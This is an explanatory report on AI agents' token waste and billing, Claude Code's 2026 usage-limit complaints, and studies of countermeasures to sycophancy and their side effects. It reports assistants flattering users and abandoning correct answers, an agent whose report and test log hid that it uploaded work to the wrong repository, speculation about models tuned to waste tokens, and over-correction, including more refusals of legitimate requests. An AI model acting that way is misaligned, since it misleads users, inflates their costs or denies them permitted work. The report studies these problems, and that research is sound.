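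Token spending and output are also only loosely related in a real company. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, compared five weeks of token use by 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with their commits, the changes they saved to the company's code. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those at the 90th percentile of token use used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. But agents also do useful work that never becomes a commit, such as research and planning. In a company survey, technical staff reported using their agents for such tasks in nearly nine out of ten evaluations. Token spending is therefore a poor measure of what an engineer produces, and the study does not show how much of it was wasted.

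### How much of an agent's output is waste

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, tried to measure waste directly. They defined it as anything one could remove from the record of an agent's work without losing useful work. They recorded six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi-K3, as they handled customer service, software repairs and general tasks with many tools. Another model then read each complete record and marked four kinds of waste:

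- restating what is already in the conversation, such as repeating the same plan before every step
- fetching the same unchanged information again
- padding, such as announcing an action just before taking it
- detours, meaning exploration that seemed reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary

About 18% of output tokens were waste by this definition. For more than 45% of tasks, one agent's wasted output was longer than the entire output of another agent that solved the same task.

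Detours made up most of the waste for almost every model, and are also the most debatable kind. If an agent opens three likely files and finds the fault in the third, the judge, which reviews the completed search, can mark the first two as detours, even though nothing available to the agent at the time ruled them out. Zeng and colleagues call the other three kinds strict waste because an agent could have avoided them at the time. The share that a careful agent could have avoided without hindsight is therefore well below 18%.

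The researchers also tested whether the strict waste was dispensable by deleting it from the earlier part of Kimi-K3's runs and letting the model continue. On software repairs, success rates stayed the same whether they deleted it a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of open-ended tasks with many unfamiliar tools, deletion after the first turn lowered the success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%, though later deletions made little difference. The judge had evidently marked some useful text as waste, at least early in a task.

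In a further test, a judge removed restated and padded text from Kimi-K3's reasoning while the model worked. The results were:

| Reasoning deleted | Software repairs solved | MCP-Atlas tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Restated and padded text (41% on repairs, 46% on MCP-Atlas) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Nearly half of this model's reasoning could be deleted with little loss of success. The deletions saved no money on that reasoning, because the model had already written it. None of these tests covered detours, so the largest part of the 18% rests only on the judge's opinion.

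Waste varied more between kinds of task than between the six models. It was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, where agents must first work out which tools they need. Models that wasted less were often just as successful, so good results do not seem to require waste. The comparison between models covers only their visible replies and tool calls, because Kimi-K3 is the only one whose full reasoning is visible. A model that uses many unnecessary tokens in hidden reasoning, which users usually pay for, would therefore look less wasteful than it is.

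An agent can also overspend without producing much removable text. When Zeng and colleagues raised Kimi-K3's reasoning effort from low to high, its success rate rose from 69.7% to 78.4%. Raising the effort to the maximum brought no measurable further improvement. On tasks the model solved at both high and maximum effort, maximum effort cost 1.62 times as much, but the share of output that the judge marked as waste rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. Most of the extra reasoning looked sensible passage by passage, even though it did not change the result. The 18% figure can therefore leave out avoidable spending and include work that was reasonable at the time.

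### Why 18% of the output is not 18% of the bill

In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026), of the company PointFive, analysed the actual bills for 2,848 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 103 tasks were fairly short, with about 4.5 turns per run. An average run read about 117,000 tokens from the cache, wrote about 12,000 to it and generated about 715.

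Anthropic's published rate for reading from the cache is a tenth of the normal input price, and its rate for writing to the short-term cache is 1.25 times that price. With the illustrative prices used earlier, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the average run would cost about 9 cents:

| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
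| Read from the cache | 117,000 | $0.30 | 3.5 cents | 38.6% |
| Written to the cache | 12,000 | $3.75 | 4.5 cents | 49.5% |
| Output | 715 | $15.00 | 1.1 cents | 11.8% |

If 18% of the output is waste, those tokens cost about 0.2 cents, or 2% of the bill. Bai and colleagues give OpenAI's published GPT-5 prices per million tokens as $1.25 for input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output. At those prices, the same run would cost 3.7 cents, and the wasted output would account for about 3.5% of that. Output made up 10.4% of the bills that Weinberger and Hozez examined. They could not attribute another 8.7%, some of which was probably hidden reasoning.

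However, this calculation includes only the wasted tokens, and an unnecessary step costs much more than the text of its command. Suppose the agent in the table opens a 2,000-token file that it has already read. The command takes about 160 output tokens, which cost 0.2 cents. The model must also reread its history of about 26,000 tokens, for 0.8 cents, and the software writes the file to the cache again, for another 0.75 cents. Together, these charges add almost a fifth to the bill, whereas 160 tokens of padding in the final answer would add less than 3%. The waste that Zeng and colleagues found could therefore cost well over 2% of the bill, depending on how much of it consisted of extra steps.

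Cutting tokens can raise the bill. Weinberger and Hozez tested software that shortens search results, test logs and other tool output before the model reads them. The most aggressive version removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool output, but the average bill rose by 6.8% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 11.3%). Tool output accounted for only about 3.3% of costs, so removing 38.4% of it could save at most 1.3%. The agents also took slightly more turns, 4.69 on average instead of 4.46, and sent the conversation history again each time.

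Weinberger and Hozez found that agents did extra searching, diagnosis and testing after some of the cuts, which suggests that they were looking for information the software had removed. But this may not explain the whole increase, because the software removed almost nothing in 87 of the 100 tasks for which the researchers compared the two changes.

Claude Code sends its standing instructions and tool descriptions with every request, and these accounted for about 75% of costs on the study's benchmark. The share is presumably lower in long sessions, where the history becomes longer than the instructions. An agent needs the descriptions to use its tools, so this text is not necessarily waste, but only the software's maker can shorten it.

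*TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that part of the bill is avoidable. It describes an external controller designed to reduce costs that recur when an agent does a series of tasks in the same project. The controller lowered average token costs by 18.4% to 30.9% in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, with similar success rates.

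### Token counts that users cannot check

All of these figures assume that providers count tokens honestly. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) examines what could happen if a provider did not. It treats the problem as one of moral hazard, in which one party can gain at another's expense through actions the other cannot observe. The provider sees every token the model generates, while the user sees only the finished text and the provider's count.

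The token count is hard to dispute because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. In the paper's example, a user asks for the oldest city in the world, and the model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

One remedy would be to make providers disclose how probable each token was, so that unlikely divisions of the text into tokens would look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. However, a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. Using a simple procedure, the researchers could overcharge for a small Llama model's output by up to 11.2% without reporting an implausible token. When they restricted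 the model to more probable tokens, the maximum overcharge fell to 1.8% and then to 0.28%. They had also set the model to write with more randomness than usual, which makes odd divisions easier to pass off. Disclosure would therefore limit this kind of fraud considerably but not prevent it.

They propose charging per character. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it, so misreporting the division earns the provider nothing extra. They proved that if a pricing system adds up a price for each token, it can remove the incentive to misreport only by charging per character. If the price is $15 per million tokens and a token averages four characters, the equivalent price is $3.75 per million characters, and "Damascus" costs 0.003 cents whether the provider reports two tokens or four. The provider would keep the same average profit margin but earn less on text with few characters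 per token, which is common in languages other than English. In simulations with the Llama model, the provider lost money on 6% to 8% of answers.

Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that charging per character would not stop a model from writing too much. It also would not let users check the length of hidden reasoning, because they cannot see the characters. The change would matter less for agents than for chatbots, because most of an agent's bill is for input. If a provider doubled the output count in the 9-cent run above, the bill would rise by 12%.

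The paper shows that a provider could profit from false token counts, but it doesn't name any provider that has done so. A provider that did would breach its own terms and risk its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that companies in other industries, such as carmakers that falsified emissions data, have taken similar risks, and that small AI providers have less reputation to lose.

### Who gains when an agent wastes tokens

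Honest counting still leaves the question of who pays for waste. Suppose the 9-cent run costs its provider 6 cents in computing, and unnecessary steps add 10% to both figures. The effect depends on how the user pays:

| Payment | Effect on the user | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | Pays 0.9 cents more | Gains 0.3 cents |
| Flat fee, below the usage limit | Loses time | Loses 0.6 cents |
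| Flat fee, at the usage limit | Gets less work done | Has no extra cost, and may sell a larger plan |

Competition should limit how much a provider gains from per-token billing, because a business can switch to a model that does the same work for less. But when one run of a task can easily cost twice as much as another, a customer would need many runs to notice that one model costs 10% more than its rival.

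A flat fee gives the provider a reason to make agents use fewer tokens. But Bai and colleagues point out that subscriptions suit chatbots because a typical user consumes a limited, predictable number of tokens, whereas an agent can use a great many even on a simple problem. They expect charging by usage to remain the most practical option until someone can predict a task's cost.

A usage limit partly removes the provider's incentive to avoid wasting tokens. When a subscriber always uses the full allowance, wasted tokens replace useful ones, so the provider's costs stay the same. The provider also gains more from an upgrade than it loses from a cancellation. Anthropic's Pro plan costs $20 a month and its cheaper Max plan $100, so one upgrade adds as much revenue as four Pro cancellations lose, before the cost of the additional usage. None of these studies measured whether subscribers who hit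 their limits are more likely to upgrade or to leave.

A flat fee can also give a provider a reason to cut work that the user needs, by making the model reason less or answer too briefly. The subscriber's agent could then cost little to run and produce no unnecessary text, but get more answers wrong.

Some employers have also given staff an incentive to use more tokens. Agarwal and colleagues cite reports that the software company Salesforce set minimum monthly targets for spending on tokens, and that a Meta employee built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens. An engineer with such a target has little reason to complain about an agent that wastes them.

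### Claude Code's usage limits in March and April 2026

Claude Code subscribers began complaining on 23 March 2026 that their allowances were running out too quickly. MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* describes people on Max plans using up five-hour sessions in one or two hours on work that had caused no problems before. One subscriber to the $200 plan saw usage jump from 21% to 100% after one prompt.

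Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, because demand was growing. Weekly limits would stay the same. He expected about 7% of users to reach session limits they would not have reached before.

The complaints continued, and in early April Anthropic's Lydia Hallie explained the problem more fully. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*, the two main causes Hallie named were tighter limits at peak hours and very long sessions, whose contexts could now grow to 1 million tokens. Anthropic had also fixed some bugs, but Hallie said none had caused incorrect billing. Hallie advised subscribers to use the smaller Sonnet model instead of Opus, which used up limits about twice as fast, and to start new sessions instead of continuing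 old ones.

PiunikaWeb reported that many subscribers thought the company was blaming them. One subscriber had alleged that two caching bugs sometimes made tokens cost up to 20 times as much.

Anthropic later found another cause. On 26 March it had released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, but a coding error made the software keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. The cached history then no longer matched what the software was sending, so the model had to process it again. In its engineering account, Anthropic says it believes this drove the reports of limits "draining faster than expected". The company fixed the bug on 10 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

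Such a bug can greatly increase costs. At the example prices, reading a 100,000-token history from the cache costs 3 cents, while writing it to the cache again costs 37.5 cents, or 12.5 times as much. If Anthropic's usage limits weigh tokens roughly as its prices do, a few such turns could use up an allowance the subscriber expected to last for hours. The alleged twentyfold increase is unconfirmed, but an effect of that order is possible.

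The bug does not necessarily contradict Hallie's statement about billing. Anthropic's meter may have correctly counted tokens that the software should never have processed, in which case subscribers still got less work out of their allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company eventually reset usage limits for all subscribers.

The bug cannot explain all the complaints either, since the first came three days before Anthropic released it. Limits had also been changing for other reasons. A promotion that doubled allowances outside peak hours ended on 28 March, in the middle of the episode. Less than a month before the complaints began, Anthropic had reset limits because of a different caching bug. Around the new year, subscribers had complained after another temporary increase expired, and Anthropic denied that it had tightened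 the normal limits.

A subscriber watching a usage meter could not tell whether it was climbing faster because of the time of day, a long conversation, a caching bug or a smaller allowance. During the new-year complaints, Techzine's *Claude developers concerned about usage limits* reported that missing or incomplete usage statistics made it hard for developers to see where their tokens were going. Subscribers also had difficulty checking the advertised allowance. Anthropic sells the Max plans as 5 or 20 times the usage of Pro, but the number of messages subscribers can send depends on the model and on the length of the messages, files and conversation.

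Customers are now suing Anthropic over that advertising. In June 2026 a customer from Washington, D.C., sued the company, alleging that its Max plans provided far less usage than promised. Engadget's *Anthropic hit with lawsuit over its Claude Max usage limits* reports that one five-hour session had used 15% of the customer's weekly allowance on the $200 plan. At that rate, seven sessions would use up the allowance. Anthropic declined to comment, and The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* noted that the allegations were unproven. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* reports that a group of users filed another suit on 8 September, accusing the company of failing to make the plan's limits clear. Both cases concern what Anthropic promised to sell, so neither would establish that Claude wastes tokens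 on purpose.

### Whether anyone tunes models to waste tokens

None of these studies found a developer training a model to use more tokens than a task needs. They were very unlikely to find this, because they examined finished products and not the rewards that companies use in training. Their findings often have an ordinary explanation.

Some of the waste comes from faults in the software around the model. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 in agent software from several companies and open-source projects. They found that OpenCode, OpenClaw and Kimi Code CLI started software-repair tasks in the wrong Python environment, so programs failed to load and the agents kept retrying. Kimi Code CLI also rejected a timeout setting that it had offered the model, so the model had to repeat the command. Like Anthropic's caching bug, these faults use up tokens without making the product better or more appealing.

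Two other changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 reduced usage. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make the agent respond faster. It later called this decision a mistake, according to LeadDev, and reversed it on 7 April. On 16 April, it instructed Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply. devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks* reports that later tests linked this instruction to a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days. A company trying to use up its subscribers' allowances would have had no reason to make either change. Both fit better with the opposite risk, that a flat fee gives the company a reason to limit usage, although Anthropic's stated reason for the first was speed.

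This evidence concerns one company's subscription product, but businesses also pay for the same models by the token. A model could learn wasteful habits without anyone intending it. If training rewards an agent for solving a task and does not penalize extra steps, nothing discourages it from rereading the same file repeatedly. That would explain why some models search for so long before giving up. It would be a form of capture if a developer noticed the habit and left it in place because it raised revenue, but no public evidence shows that this has happened.

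Needless edits and engagement hooks also add tokens, and the evidence about whether providers intend them is no better. Outsiders could test for deliberate tuning by giving the same model the same tasks through a flat-fee subscription and through a connection billed per token, with identical agent software and settings. If the model consistently took more steps under per-token billing, where each step earns the provider money, that would be the first direct support for the suspicion.

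## Tests of countermeasures and their side effects

Users cannot retrain an assistant, but they can choose how to word their requests and what standing instructions to give. Researchers have tested several of these wordings and instructions, mostly by measuring how much sycophancy remains. Fewer have checked whether the assistant becomes needlessly critical or rejects correct objections.

### Asking instead of telling

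One piece of advice is to phrase a view as a question instead of asserting it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Don't Tell*, a study at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They had GPT-5 write 40 yes-or-no questions with no agreed answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They also turned each question into ten assertions, which affirmed or denied the claim as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") or a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). Some attributed the view to "the user" instead of "I".

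GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded every reply from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and three related faults.

Dubois and colleagues found that questions drew almost no sycophancy. Scores for assertions were 24 percentage points higher, which would be 3.6 points on a 15-point scale. That gap is hard to reconcile with the median score of 1 they also report, so their comparisons between wordings are more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

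They estimated that changing a plain statement into a question divided the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 16. Changing a belief into a plain statement divided the odds by 2.4, but changing a conviction into a belief divided them by only 1.1, so merely sounding less certain does little. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they varied the wording of unsupported assumptions. For several models, the sharpest contrast was between hedged wordings or requests for reassurance and a request for an independent judgement.

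Questions did better partly because of how the test was designed. A neutral question contains no opinion, so a reply can hardly agree with it too much. The questions also had no right answers, so the experiment could not show whether asking makes replies more accurate.

A second experiment is more informative because the user's assertion stayed the same and only the handling of it changed. The estimates imply these odds of a higher sycophancy score:

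| Handling of the assertion | Odds, compared with no countermeasure |
|---|---|
| The model gets an instruction to answer "without being sycophantic" | 0.54 |
| The model rewrites the assertion as a question, then answers it | 0.38 |
| A second model rewrites it, and the first sees only the question | 0.19 |

Rewriting the assertion as a question worked better than the plain instruction, and it worked best when the answering model never saw the original assertion. A person who asks a question from the start gets the same benefit without a second model, though someone who argued for an answer earlier in the conversation probably benefits less. Changing "I" to "the user" helped only slightly, and less than the plain instruction.

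Of the two graders, Sonnet 4.5 gave systematically higher scores than GPT-5, and on the statistical scale the difference was larger than the effect of having the model rewrite the assertion itself. The analysis adjusted for this, so the ranking in the table stands, but a company that used only one grader could get a very different impression of how sycophantic its product is.

All the exchanges were single turns about hobbies, relationships, mental health or medicine. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change a user's meaning. If an analyst writes "growth was 10%, so draft the memo", an assistant that only answers the question "was growth 10%?" leaves out the memo.

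### Instructions to the assistant

Many people add a line such as "don't be sycophantic" to their settings. This instruction halved the odds of sycophancy in Dubois and colleagues' test, but *SWAY* (2026) found that its effect varied greatly between models. In some models it had no effect or increased sycophancy.

*SWAY* asked models debatable yes-or-no questions with a hint about the expected answer, and measured how far the hint moved the reply. It compared the plain instruction with a reasoning procedure in which the model considers both the hinted answer and its opposite before deciding. The procedure brought the effect of the hint close to zero in most models, including some that the plain instruction had made worse. It also worked on two other sets of questions, although the examples in its instructions came only from the first set.

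A model could achieve the same score by always answering "yes", since the hint would then have no effect. *SWAY* checked for this and found that the answers remained mixed. Claude Sonnet, for example, said yes 58.5% of the time and no 41.5%. This rules out constant answers, but a model could still ignore the hints and answer incorrectly.

In BrokenMath, telling models to check whether a problem was valid roughly halved DeepSeek's sycophancy rate. This also suggests that instructions that give the model something to do are more reliable than instructions that name a fault to avoid, although no study here compared the two kinds across a full range of office tasks.

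Some instructions tell the model to trust the user less. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tested one over several rounds of objections. The instruction began "Be skeptical of information that comes directly from the user" and told the model to rely on its own knowledge. This is risky at work because the model can learn some facts only from the user, such as when the analyst knows whether the hotel has signed a contract for another order.

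*The Silicon Mirror* (Shah, 2026) describes software that looks for persuasion tactics in the user's messages, limits the context the model can see when the risk of sycophancy seems high, and has an auditor reject sycophantic drafts. On 437 adversarial scenarios based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Claude Sonnet 4's sycophancy rate fell from 9.6% to 1.4% (from about 42 scenarios to six), and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 46.0% to 14.2%.

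These are large reductions, but they come from the whole package, so the critic may account for only part of them. The figures also count only sycophantic replies, so a critic that rejected every agreeable draft, even the accurate ones, would score well. Having the auditor read each draft and the model write replacements also adds a small token cost.

### One flawed plan in three wordings

The following example is invented, and nobody has tested these exact requests. A product manager has written a launch plan for 3,000 units. Shipping will cost $6 a unit, but the budget leaves out the $18,000. The manager could ask for a review in any of these ways:

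| Request | What it reveals about the user | What it reveals about the task |
|---|---|---|
| "I've spent a month on this launch plan and I'm convinced it's ready. Can you look it over before my director sees it?" | The user wrote the plan, worked hard on it, considers it finished and will soon show it to a superior | Somebody wants a review of some kind |
| "Is this launch plan ready to go to the director?" | Somebody is thinking of sending it | The answer is yes or no |
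| "List every cost this plan creates and whether the budget covers it. What is the strongest reason to delay?" | Nothing about whether the user likes the plan | The assistant should check the costs and raise an objection |

The first request gives the assistant several reasons to be kind and nothing specific to check. The second removes the opinion, but an assistant could still answer "yes, with a few small changes" after reading only for clarity. The third would probably expose the missing $18,000 even if the assistant tended to flatter, because it would have to consider shipping to complete the list.

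The third request asks for a reason to delay whether or not a good one exists, so the manager should also ask whether that reason would change the decision. A manager who leaves out opinions should still include the facts. If the distributor pays for shipping, for example, the manager needs to tell the assistant, because the budget is then correct.

### Habits that follow from the evidence

The studies behind the following habits did not test them as remedies for people at work. They are reasonable inferences.

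**Hiding one's opinion and authorship.** Sharma and colleagues found that assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to have written it, so "review this report" should get a franker reply than "review my report". Attributing the work to a colleague might make the assistant too harsh, and it probably helps less, because replacing "I" with "the user" had only a small effect.

A model that has approved a forecast tends to stay consistent with that approval. Starting a new conversation with only the forecast removes that history and uses fewer tokens, but the user must supply any relevant documents again.

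**Switching off memory.** Stored profiles made several models less willing to disagree. Shomik Jain, who helped test this, warns in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that people who hand over their thinking to a model for a long time may end up in an echo chamber. But memory can also hold useful facts, such as when a company's financial year ends. Where the product allows it, deleting only the notes about the user's expertise and preferences may be a better compromise than switching memory off.

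**Asking for the strongest objection** resembles the procedure in *SWAY*, which made models consider the opposite answer. But *SWAY* then let the model choose, whereas a user who asks only for objections will get nothing else.

**Testing for inconsistency.** *LLM Sycophancy* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that some users already test assistants for inconsistency, while others compare answers from different assistants. To test for inconsistency, an analyst could tell the assistant in one session that a forecast looks too high and in another that it looks too low. If it agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence about the forecast. Comparing assistants is less informative when both receive the same leading question, since it may sway both.

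**Checking an agent's report against the files and test results.** The agent that uploaded its work to the wrong repository would have fooled anyone who read only its report or even its test log. Looking in the right repository would have revealed the error in seconds. It is therefore usually more useful to check the result the user needs than the activity the agent describes. A second AI with the full record can help check long reports.

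**Capping spending.** A cap limits the loss from a run that has gone wrong, though it doesn't make the agent less wasteful. If a task usually costs $1, a $5 cap leaves room for the ordinary twofold variation that Bai and colleagues found and stops a run that would otherwise cost $30. But the agent may be close to finishing when it reaches the cap, so it helps if the user can inspect the work and decide whether to continue.

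### What developers can change

Developers can change the fine-tuning data. In 2023, a Google team found sycophancy in the company's PaLM models and reduced it by fine-tuning models on simple synthetic examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. Anthropic's synthetic guidance scenarios use a similar idea.

If the user is wrong in every training example, a model can learn to disagree instead of learning to check. A developer could avoid this by pairing cases. In one, the analyst would defend a forecast inflated by the hotel's order, and in the other she would defend the same growth rate with a signed contract for repeat orders. She would sound equally confident in both, so the model could learn which reply was right only by checking the documents.

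Graders also need to distinguish warranted agreement from sycophancy. A grader that penalises all agreement would mark down "yes, this is solid" even when the forecast is sound. A validity-aware grader, such as the one Meta's researchers built, avoids this by checking the user's claim first. Their grader is accurate enough to compare models, but using it as a training reward would be riskier because training would reinforce any responses it wrongly rewards. On office tasks, it could judge the claim only if it also received the spreadsheet.

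Steering adds a direction to a model's internal activity, at a chosen strength, while the model runs, and requires no retraining. Sun and colleagues linked more than one direction to the presence of a person being addressed. They derived one of these by comparing replies to instructions such as "respond to what the user says" with replies to instructions such as "continue the following text".

Steering the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B away from conversation along this direction had these effects:

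| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of the user in Reddit disputes (score) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Acceptance of the user's framing in the same disputes (score) | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Correct answers abandoned after "Are you sure?" | 72% | 67% |
| Turns before the model first changed sides in a debate | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Validation fell by half, but the model abandoned correct answers only about 7% less often. A developer who looked only at validation would think the problem half solved, but an analyst who needs the model to stand by a correct figure would barely notice a difference. The result also suggests that comforting a user and giving in to an objection depend on partly separate mechanisms.

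Steering can disturb useful abilities too. When Sun and colleagues removed such directions completely, the models usually got worse at working out who was being addressed in a group conversation, which an assistant needs to do when it summarises meetings. Only someone with access to a model's internals can steer it, which excludes nearly everyone who uses a commercial assistant.

### Over-correction

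An assistant can become less sycophantic by becoming harsher or more stubborn. Caulfield argues in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful* that developers cannot make a model always correct users who are wrong, because the model is not always right. Such a rule would make it "correct" people who know better.

Anthropic measures one form of over-correction, "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising in tone towards the user. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that these were slightly more common than in Sonnet 4.6, while sycophancy fell markedly. The two changes may be connected, but the models differ in many ways, and the card does not attribute one change to the other. As with sycophancy, a slight change in the audit's average could be noticeable in use.

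The same card reports a similar trade-off in security. In Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused legitimate ones more often. Anthropic tested both kinds of request in this case, so the increase in mistaken refusals was visible.

Tone is only part of over-correction, since a model can politely reject a correct objection or be blunt and right. Measuring over-correction requires both correct and mistaken objections. In a made-up test, users object to 100 answers and are right 40 times. An ordinary assistant gives in to 15% of the mistaken objections and accepts 80% of the correct ones. When instructed to hold firm, it gives in to 5% of the mistaken objections but accepts only 30% of the correct ones.

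| Error | Ordinary assistant | Told to hold firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 9 | 3 |
| Rejects a correct objection | 8 | 28 |
| Total | 17 | 31 |

The instruction nearly doubled the total number of errors, though a test that counted only the first row would show sycophancy falling by two-thirds. At these rates, holding firm reduces total errors only if fewer than one in six user objections are correct. That might be true of people guessing at trivia, but it is a poor assumption about accountants discussing their own accounts.

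Several current tests don't penalize models for overcorrecting. In ELEPHANT's Reddit disputes, the forum always blamed the writer, so a model that blamed every writer would get a perfect score. Jiang and colleagues gave coding agents only programs that were already in good shape, so an agent that refused every request would look ideal. Adding disputes in which the writer was blameless and programs with a real fault would reveal both problems.
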